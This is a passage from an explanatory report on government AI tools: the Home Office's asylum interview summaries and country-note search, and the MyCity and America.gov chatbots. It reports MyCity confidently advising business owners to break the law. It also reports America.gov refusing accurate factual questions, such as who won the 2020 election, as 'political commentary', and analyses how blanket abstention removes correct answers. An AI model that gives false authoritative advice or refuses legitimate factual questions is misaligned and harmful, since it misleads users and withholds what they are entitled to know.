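| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
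| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Caseworkers saved the 23 minutes when reviewing the transcript. Of the 37 minutes, they saved about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Caseworkers logged their own cases, and the department chose the offices because they were available, so the savings may differ elsewhere.

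The evaluation also reports that 23% of users (six of only 26 survey respondents) were not fully confident in the interview summaries. Just 42% thought the summary gave the right amount of information. For the search tool, 79% of 39 respondents were confident that it represented the country notes accurately, and 5% (two people) were not.

The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left references out of the pilot version to keep it technically simple, and some caseworkers said this was why the tool saved them little time. A reference to a question number would let a caseworker check a suspicious statement in seconds. References would help much less with omissions, because a fact missing from the summary has no reference.

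### How screening protected the pilot

In the pilot, technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. This was a sensible precaution with real claims, but in live use caseworkers see all the summaries, so the pilot tested a different system from the one now in use.

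The Home Office then reviewed a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion met its standard with and without the tool. It also reported that none of the failures were related to the tool. Both results are unsurprising because specialists had already removed the summaries most likely to cause a wrong decision. The pilot therefore could not show whether caseworkers notice a bad summary, or how missing one affects the decision.

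The comparison would have been weak even without the screening. The evaluation does not report how many decisions the reviewers checked. If they checked all 429 logged cases and about half of the decisions passed, chance could have produced a difference of up to about 11 percentage points between the groups.

The time-saving figure is also incomplete, because it counts the minutes caseworkers saved but leaves out the minutes specialists spent checking every summary against its transcript.

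The evaluation recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout and monitoring accuracy closely afterwards. A year later, an MP asked about error rates. Norris, the minister responsible for asylum, replied on 20 April 2026 by repeating the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% (*Asylum*, 2026). The summary tool went live a week later.

### The live failure rate and its definition

Home Office experts checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. Illingworth reports that 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. Summaries that failed or that a reviewer flagged went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed.

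| | Pilot | Live, first review | Live, second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 | 56 of the 203 |
| Failed | 9% | 45 (22%) | 30 (15% of the 203) |

The 22% and 15% should not be added because they are not separate groups. If the second review corrects mistakes in the first, 15% is the better estimate. At least 11 of the 56 summaries had not failed the first review, so the second must also have considered some doubtful cases.

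Both live rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but they measure something different. ORG calls them significantly higher, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The pilot's specialists rejected summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. In live use, a summary fails if the expert considers it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores it 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. Reviewers also score three other criteria, including relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot fail a summary.

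The summary that leaves out the police visit to the brother could therefore pass. What it says matches the transcript, and an expert might well find it useful for getting to know the case. Another expert might fail it because they consider a summary without that fact useless. Whether an omission counts towards the 22% failure rate depends on how reviewers interpret "useful", so the true share of summaries with an important omission could be higher.

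A summary can fail because it is vague or badly organised, so the 22% is not a hallucination rate either. The legal opinion criticises the pilot's 9% for the same reason, since the Home Office did not say whether the model had invented things or merely summarised badly. Publishing the scores for each criterion would clear up much of this. The department has also refused to publish the prompt, so outsiders cannot tell whether it lists the facts that every summary must include. The prompts that reduced omissions in clinical notes included such a list.

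### What 203 checks can show

ORG's most quoted finding is that experts checked just 0.3% of the summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, so the percentage is based on an estimate. The department handles about 17,500 cases a month, or roughly 70,000 in four months. But the tool went live only on 27 April, and some of those cases may not have involved a new summary, so the true share is probably higher than 0.3%, though still likely small.

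The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on how many summaries are checked, and hardly at all on what share of the total they make up. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the true error rate when 10% of the summaries checked contain an error, for samples of different sizes.

| Summaries checked | Errors found | Plausible true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2% to 27% |
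| 100 | 10 | 5% to 18% |
| 300 | 30 | 7% to 14% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8% to 12% |

With 3 errors in 30 summaries, a manager could not tell a very good tool from one that gets more than a quarter of cases wrong. The Home Office's sample of 203 gives a much narrower range, about 17% to 28% for 45 failures and about 11% to 20% for 30. Both ranges assume that the experts chose the summaries at random. If they picked difficult cases, or cases from a few offices, the result could be too high or too low, and a larger sample chosen the same way would not correct it.

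The sample is too small to compare groups of claimants. If 30 of the 203 summaries concerned people from one country and three failed, the range for that country's failure rate would again be 2% to 27%. Interviews conducted through an interpreter or about an unfamiliar political movement may be harder to summarise, and the overall failure rate would not show this. The Home Office said in its own evaluation that its pilot was too small to test for such differences and that they needed monitoring.

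A larger audit would take little time compared with what the tool is supposed to save. Checking 500 summaries would measure a failure rate of 15% to within about three points. If each check took 72 minutes, roughly the time a caseworker without the tool spent on a transcript, the audit would take 600 hours. If the tool saves 23 minutes a case, it would save that much time over about 1,600 cases. Checking 500 summaries for each of ten nationalities would use up the time saved on nearly 16,000 cases, so the department might do that once a year and run the smaller audit more often.

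An audit estimates how often the tool fails, but it protects only the claimants whose summaries it includes. The others rely on their caseworkers to catch errors.

### Can the caseworker catch the error?

The Home Office argues that people decide every claim and that the summary is only an aid. In an answer of 28 April 2026, Norris said that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding. In its quality checks, the department also assesses whether a decision took account of every document. If caseworkers do read everything, an error in the summary should do limited harm, because they will find the correct information in the transcript.

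Alsherif and Deen (2026) give a different account in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, writing that caseworkers do not have to check the tools' output against the source. Both accounts can be true, because a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing it line by line with the summary. Whether they notice a discrepancy then depends on their memory and attention.

A caseworker who reads only the summary may notice some hallucinations, such as a date that contradicts another document, but she has almost no chance of noticing an omission. If a fluent summary describes the police search but leaves out the visit to the brother, she would know about the visit only if she read the transcript or remembered it from conducting the interview.

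Caseworkers' memory of the interview is an unreliable backup for checking AI summaries. In a 2025 survey of 252 caseworkers, reported in *An inspection of asylum casework* by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), 27% said that their unit only sometimes, rarely or never used the "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also decides the claim. ICIBI also found that 42% of decision makers had left in a year, typically after about 11 months in the job. Many claims must therefore pass to someone who never met the claimant.

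Access to the source may not be enough either. Evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues judged answers about a story they could consult, but still accepted many wrong ones. Caseworkers have training and far more time, but they also need to notice missing facts, which are usually harder to spot than false answers. The doctors who found so many omissions in AI-written clinical notes worked in pairs on each note, which caseworkers with a queue of claims cannot do.

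Neither Home Office pilot tested how often caseworkers catch errors. The evaluation relied on interviews, in which no caseworker felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. People are poor judges of what influences their decisions, and caseworkers can't report omissions they didn't notice.

In live use, caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If the tool had produced only 10,000 summaries in that time and 15% were poor, there would have been 1,500 to report. The low number of reports is therefore not evidence that the summaries are accurate. However, the gap does not measure how many poor summaries caseworkers missed, because some will have noticed a problem and carried on with the transcript without reporting it.

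### Where the 23 minutes come from

The tool saved caseworkers 23 minutes per transcript, or 32% of the review time, so a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and about 49 with it.

| What the caseworker does | Time | Would she find an omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the transcript without a summary | About 72 minutes | There is no summary to mislead her |
| Works as the pilot group did | About 49 minutes | Only if it is in a part she reads carefully |
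| Reads the summary, then the transcript as carefully as before | Over 72 minutes | Very probably |

Illingworth argues that a summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces reading the record. This is mostly right, but it overlooks caseworkers who return to a case weeks after reading the full transcript. They could read the summary instead of rereading the transcript, and pilot users did describe it as a refresher. A summary might also help caseworkers read faster by showing them what to look for, although they might then skim whatever it left out.

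The published evaluation does not report how much of each transcript caseworkers read, so it cannot show whether the time saving is harmless or dangerous. The Home Office could find out by recording which pages caseworkers open and for how long. Until it does, ministers cannot safely assume that caseworkers can save the full 23 minutes and still check every summary completely.

Work pressure makes caseworkers less likely to spend the time saved by AI summaries on checking them against transcripts. In the inspector's survey, 84% said senior managers put quantity first, and only 26% said they regularly met their targets. The survey predates the summary tool's rollout and does not prove that anyone skips transcripts, but it suggests that caseworkers would be tempted to.

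Later quality checks offer limited further protection. The Home Office aims to sample 2% of decisions, and the inspector calculated that 54% of those sampled in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, against a target of 75%. The checks do not cover the summary. A reviewer would have to read the transcript to discover that a decision had ignored the visit to the brother.

The tool might also weaken decisions in a way that counting errors would not detect. Open Rights Group's *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* argues that officials organise their thoughts by writing summaries themselves. This is plausible, particularly for new staff, but the pilot was not designed to test it.

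So far, there is little sign of the promised speed in the department's output. Campbell reports in *The Home Office's new "ChatGPT-style" LLM tool is riddled with mistakes* that the government told the media the tool would save "44 years of time". ORG found that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% below the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases also affect these figures, so they do not show that the tool slowed anyone down.

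### The search tool has no published error rate

The evidence on the search tool is thinner. Pilot users were asked whether they were confident in its answers and whether the answers were sufficient, and they judged them sufficient for 82% of queries. The evaluation reports no comparison of the answers with the country notes. A caseworker who does not know what a note contains cannot judge whether the tool has left out an exception for a particular region or ethnic group.

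Caseworkers have to open the full note before relying on it, which is a safeguard if they read beyond the passage the tool points to. The notes themselves condense many other reports, so the tool produces what Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) calls summaries of summaries, and a qualification can be lost at either stage.

The inspector found that the tool's effectiveness and reliability "were varied". Of the 138 caseworkers who gave an opinion in the 2025 survey, about half agreed that the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant, a third were neutral and 15% disagreed. Most of those who had used an approved tool had used this one, but the question also covered other tools. Inspectors found that some staff had improperly used Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters, so checks on the two approved tools will not catch every AI error in asylum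 casework.

In April 2026 Norris said experts were continuing to test the search tool. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. A minister explained in the Home Office's *Asylum* that the department logs every question and can audit the logs, so restarting the testing should be fairly easy. Experts could draw a random sample each month and compare the answers with the full notes.

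### Checks that would fill the gaps

Claimants could often spot an omission in the summary at once. They can correct the record of their interview, but they cannot see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that it has used AI. Showing the summary to claimants or their lawyers would take time and sometimes require an interpreter, and claimants might dispute fair summaries as well as faulty ones. But any corrections would come before the decision instead of at an appeal.

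The Home Office told WIRED that it monitors both tools and will publish updated evaluations, and ICIBI is considering an investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). A new evaluation could directly test whether caseworkers catch errors in the summaries, a safeguard the pilot did not test. The department already has faulty summaries from the pilot and the live reviews. It could ask caseworkers to decide closed cases as an exercise, some with a faulty summary, some with a sound one and some with none, and record how long they take and whether they find the missing or false fact. With 200 decisions based on faulty summaries, it could estimate how often caseworkers catch the error to within about seven percentage points, without affecting any real claims.

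## New York's MyCity and America.gov: errors found after public launch

Only Home Office staff can query the department's asylum tools, but anyone can test a public chatbot. New York City launched one in October 2023 to explain local rules to business owners, and five months later journalists found that it was advising owners to break the law. Reporters began testing the federal government's America.gov the day it launched in September 2026.

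### False legal advice in New York

New York's chatbot was part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its business web pages. In March 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, published the results of testing it with questions a small business owner might ask. The table compares three of its answers with the law, based on The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) and *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

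| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Can a business take a cut of its workers' tips? | Yes | No |
| Can a business refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law of 2020 |
| Can a landlord discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | Yes | No, except in rare circumstances |

The chatbot also failed to give the minimum wage. The city has not explained these errors. New York's rules on cash and vouchers are stricter than those in many other places, so if the search missed the city's own page, the model may have given an answer that is correct elsewhere.

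Earlier that month, officials had praised the chatbot at a panel discussion. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, said it had "garnered trust". He also mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about bereavement refunds had led to a lawsuit, and said this "can't happen to government". A shop owner who believes a false answer has no reason to complain, so public error reports can take months to arrive, even for errors about basic rules.

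### Warnings and the error rate

Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas", according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). He kept the chatbot online, but said he had given the journalists' story to the team and told them to fix the problems. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

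Adams argued that the chatbot needed real-world use to improve. Real users ask questions that testers don't think of, but a city can learn from those questions in a limited pilot, as GDS did before releasing GOV.UK Chat to everyone.

The most visible change after the investigation was to the site's warnings. The city described the chatbot more prominently as a beta product and told visitors not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. The site had already said that the chatbot might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content", and a city spokesperson cited the existing warnings when defending the chatbot, according to TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information*.

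The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, and it answered yes, probably because the warning appeared on the web page but not in the text the model received. Such a warning cannot change the hallucination rate. It can reduce harm if it leads people to check answers, but nobody measured whether MyCity's visitors did. The warning also makes the service much less useful, since business owners came to find out what the law required of them.

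By January 2026, visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it. This requirement may have made it easier for the city to answer complaints, but a restaurant owner who followed the chatbot's advice and took workers' tips would still have broken the law.

Some answers also changed. A tenant lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord does not make repairs, and the chatbot told him firmly that they cannot. When journalists later asked the same question twice in the same words, both answers were very different from the one he received, and one added that the chatbot was not a lawyer. The city may have changed the chatbot in between, or the answers may have varied by chance.

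The Markup reports that the city later improved some answers and appeared to limit the kinds of questions the chatbot would answer. The city does not appear to have published accuracy figures from before or after these changes, so their effect on the error rate is unknown.

Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said it was costing around half a million dollars. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. Mamdani was looking for savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap, and he seems to have relied on the earlier press reports rather than a new test. By 4 February 2026, more than two years after opening the chatbot to the public, the city had taken it down with a notice that its "beta test has ended".

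### Health answers from official sources

President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 and signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with it, according to Robles's *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* (2026). The assistant uses Gemini, from Google, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company. A version due in early 2027 will let people complete forms and applications, according to Lotz's *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (2026).

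The White House promised that America.gov's AI assistant would give "simple answers only from official government sources". In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a doctor and CBS News's medical correspondent, asked it 37 questions on subjects including autism and vaccines, and found that it got some things right and others wrong.

She points out that the health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines. If an agency rewrote a page to suggest a risk that the evidence does not support, the assistant could repeat the claim and still be fully grounded. A reviewer would have to compare the answer with independent medical evidence to find the error.

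At launch, the assistant also drew on official sources to give answers that contradicted the administration. Trump had claimed that the United States was "requiring 72 jabs" for children. According to Legum's *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (2026), the assistant answered that the country did not require 72 and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention provides guidance for clinicians.

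### Political answers that disappeared and returned

Some of the assistant's answers about politics changed within hours. When the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election, the assistant answered that official sources did not show widespread fraud changing the outcome. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, it began declining to answer such questions on the grounds that they were political, according to Weissert's *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026). It also declined to say whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

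The news agency AFP saw the change a day later, according to *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026). Together, the reports show that the chatbot's shift from answers to refusals was less orderly than a single switch.

| Time | Subject of the question | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday morning | Grocery prices | Answered with official data | Legum |
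| Tuesday, during the launch | The 2020 election | Declined, after an earlier answer | Weissert |
| Tuesday afternoon | Grocery prices | Declined | Legum |
| Tuesday evening | Similar questions | Answered | Legum |
| Wednesday morning | Who won in 2020 | Declined for some Axios staff, answered for others | Lotz |
| Wednesday | Fraud in the 2020 election | Declined | The Straits Times |
| Wednesday | Inflation under Biden | Answered, contradicting Trump's claim | The Straits Times |
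| Wednesday afternoon | Who won in 2020 | Answered | Lotz |

The reason the chatbot stopped answering is not known, although the headline on Weissert's Fortune article says the White House made it stop. The White House said only that it would continue to update America.gov to provide accurate information. The federal General Services Administration did not immediately answer Axios's questions about the assistant's guardrails. Experts who spoke to Lotz suggested several possible causes, which could have acted together.

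- A changed instruction: the operator may have edited the system prompt. This would explain why refusals began so suddenly on Tuesday.
- Chance: a question about an election may be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so the same words sometimes get an answer and sometimes a refusal. This would explain why colleagues got different results on the same morning.
- Two models: Gemini and Grok may treat the same question differently.
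- Stored answers: the site says it may reuse some responses for up to two hours.

Storing answers could make a chance refusal look like policy. If the model happened to decline one question about the 2020 election, the site might show that refusal to everyone who asked the same question in the next two hours. Reporters in several cities would then see the same refusal even though no one had changed an instruction.

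In its refusals, the assistant said that it does not provide "political commentary". This suggests an instruction about politics, but that instruction may have been there from the start. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, told Lotz that the variation could be due to chance, but that guardrails might also be shaping answers to fit what the president or his party wants. A dated public record of changes to the system prompt would show whether the operator had intervened.

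An operator can change answers that quickly. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt to limit sycophancy before it had finished withdrawing the update. A government could likewise correct a false tax deadline on the day someone reports it. But a test run in the morning may no longer describe the service by the afternoon, and users cannot see what has changed.

### When abstention removes true answers

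The answers that reporters saw disappear were accurate. Biden won the 2020 election, and official data showed that grocery prices had not fallen sharply. In one refusal, the assistant classified election results as political commentary, although they are a matter of official record.

An assistant that declines to answer when it lacks evidence will mostly withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, while one that declines a whole subject will withhold right and wrong answers alike. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, and its operator then makes it decline 300 of them.

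| Questions declined | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| 300 chosen at random | 560 | 140 | 20% |
| 300 of which it got half wrong | 650 | 50 | 7% |
| 300 of which it got 5% wrong | 515 | 185 | 26% |

The number of wrong answers falls in every case, so an operator could always claim an improvement. But in the last row, the remaining answers are less reliable than before, because the assistant has stopped answering questions it handled well.

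New York's narrower chatbot could fit any of the last three rows. Without test results, the city could not know whether it had removed the chatbot's worst answers or just some answers. America.gov's refusals may be closest to the last row, because the assistants in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study handled false election claims much better than practical voting questions.

A government may have good reason to keep its assistant out of political arguments, but the assistant could still state the certified result of an election, link to the official record and decline to comment further. Reviewers can test such a rule by asking factual and opinion questions on the same subject and counting the refusals for each type separately.

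### What journalists' questions can prove

One wrong answer about tips proves that a chatbot can give illegal advice, but it does not show how often the chatbot does so. Reported errors are a biased sample because journalists choose questions that matter or that they expect to cause trouble, and readers are more likely to post screenshots of shocking answers than of correct ones.

A larger set of chosen questions has the same limitation. An audit in *BMJ Open* put 50 medical questions to each of five popular chatbots in February 2025 and found problems in about half of the answers, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The researchers designed the questions to strain the models and divided them equally among cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, according to BMJ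 Future Health (2026), so the average would change if the mix of questions matched what patients ask. The chatbots declined only two of the 250 questions, so their operators had not reduced errors by making them abstain.

Gounder's test has an advantage over a collection of screenshots because the total number of questions, 37, is known. But she chose the questions, and even a random sample of 37 would be too small to give a precise error rate.

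Only the operator has the logs needed to draw a random sample of real questions, and neither New York nor the federal government appears to have published a test based on such a sample.

Operators could also use the logs to estimate how common the errors found by journalists are. Suppose 2% of MyCity's questions were about tips and the chatbot answered three quarters of those wrongly. Wrong answers about tips would then make up 1.5% of all answers, so the overall error rate would be at least that high. Operators can do this calculation as soon as someone reports an error, and use it to see which errors affect the most people.

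An operator can also fix the wrong answers that journalists publish but leave similar errors in place, so journalists have reason to hold back some of their questions for a second test.
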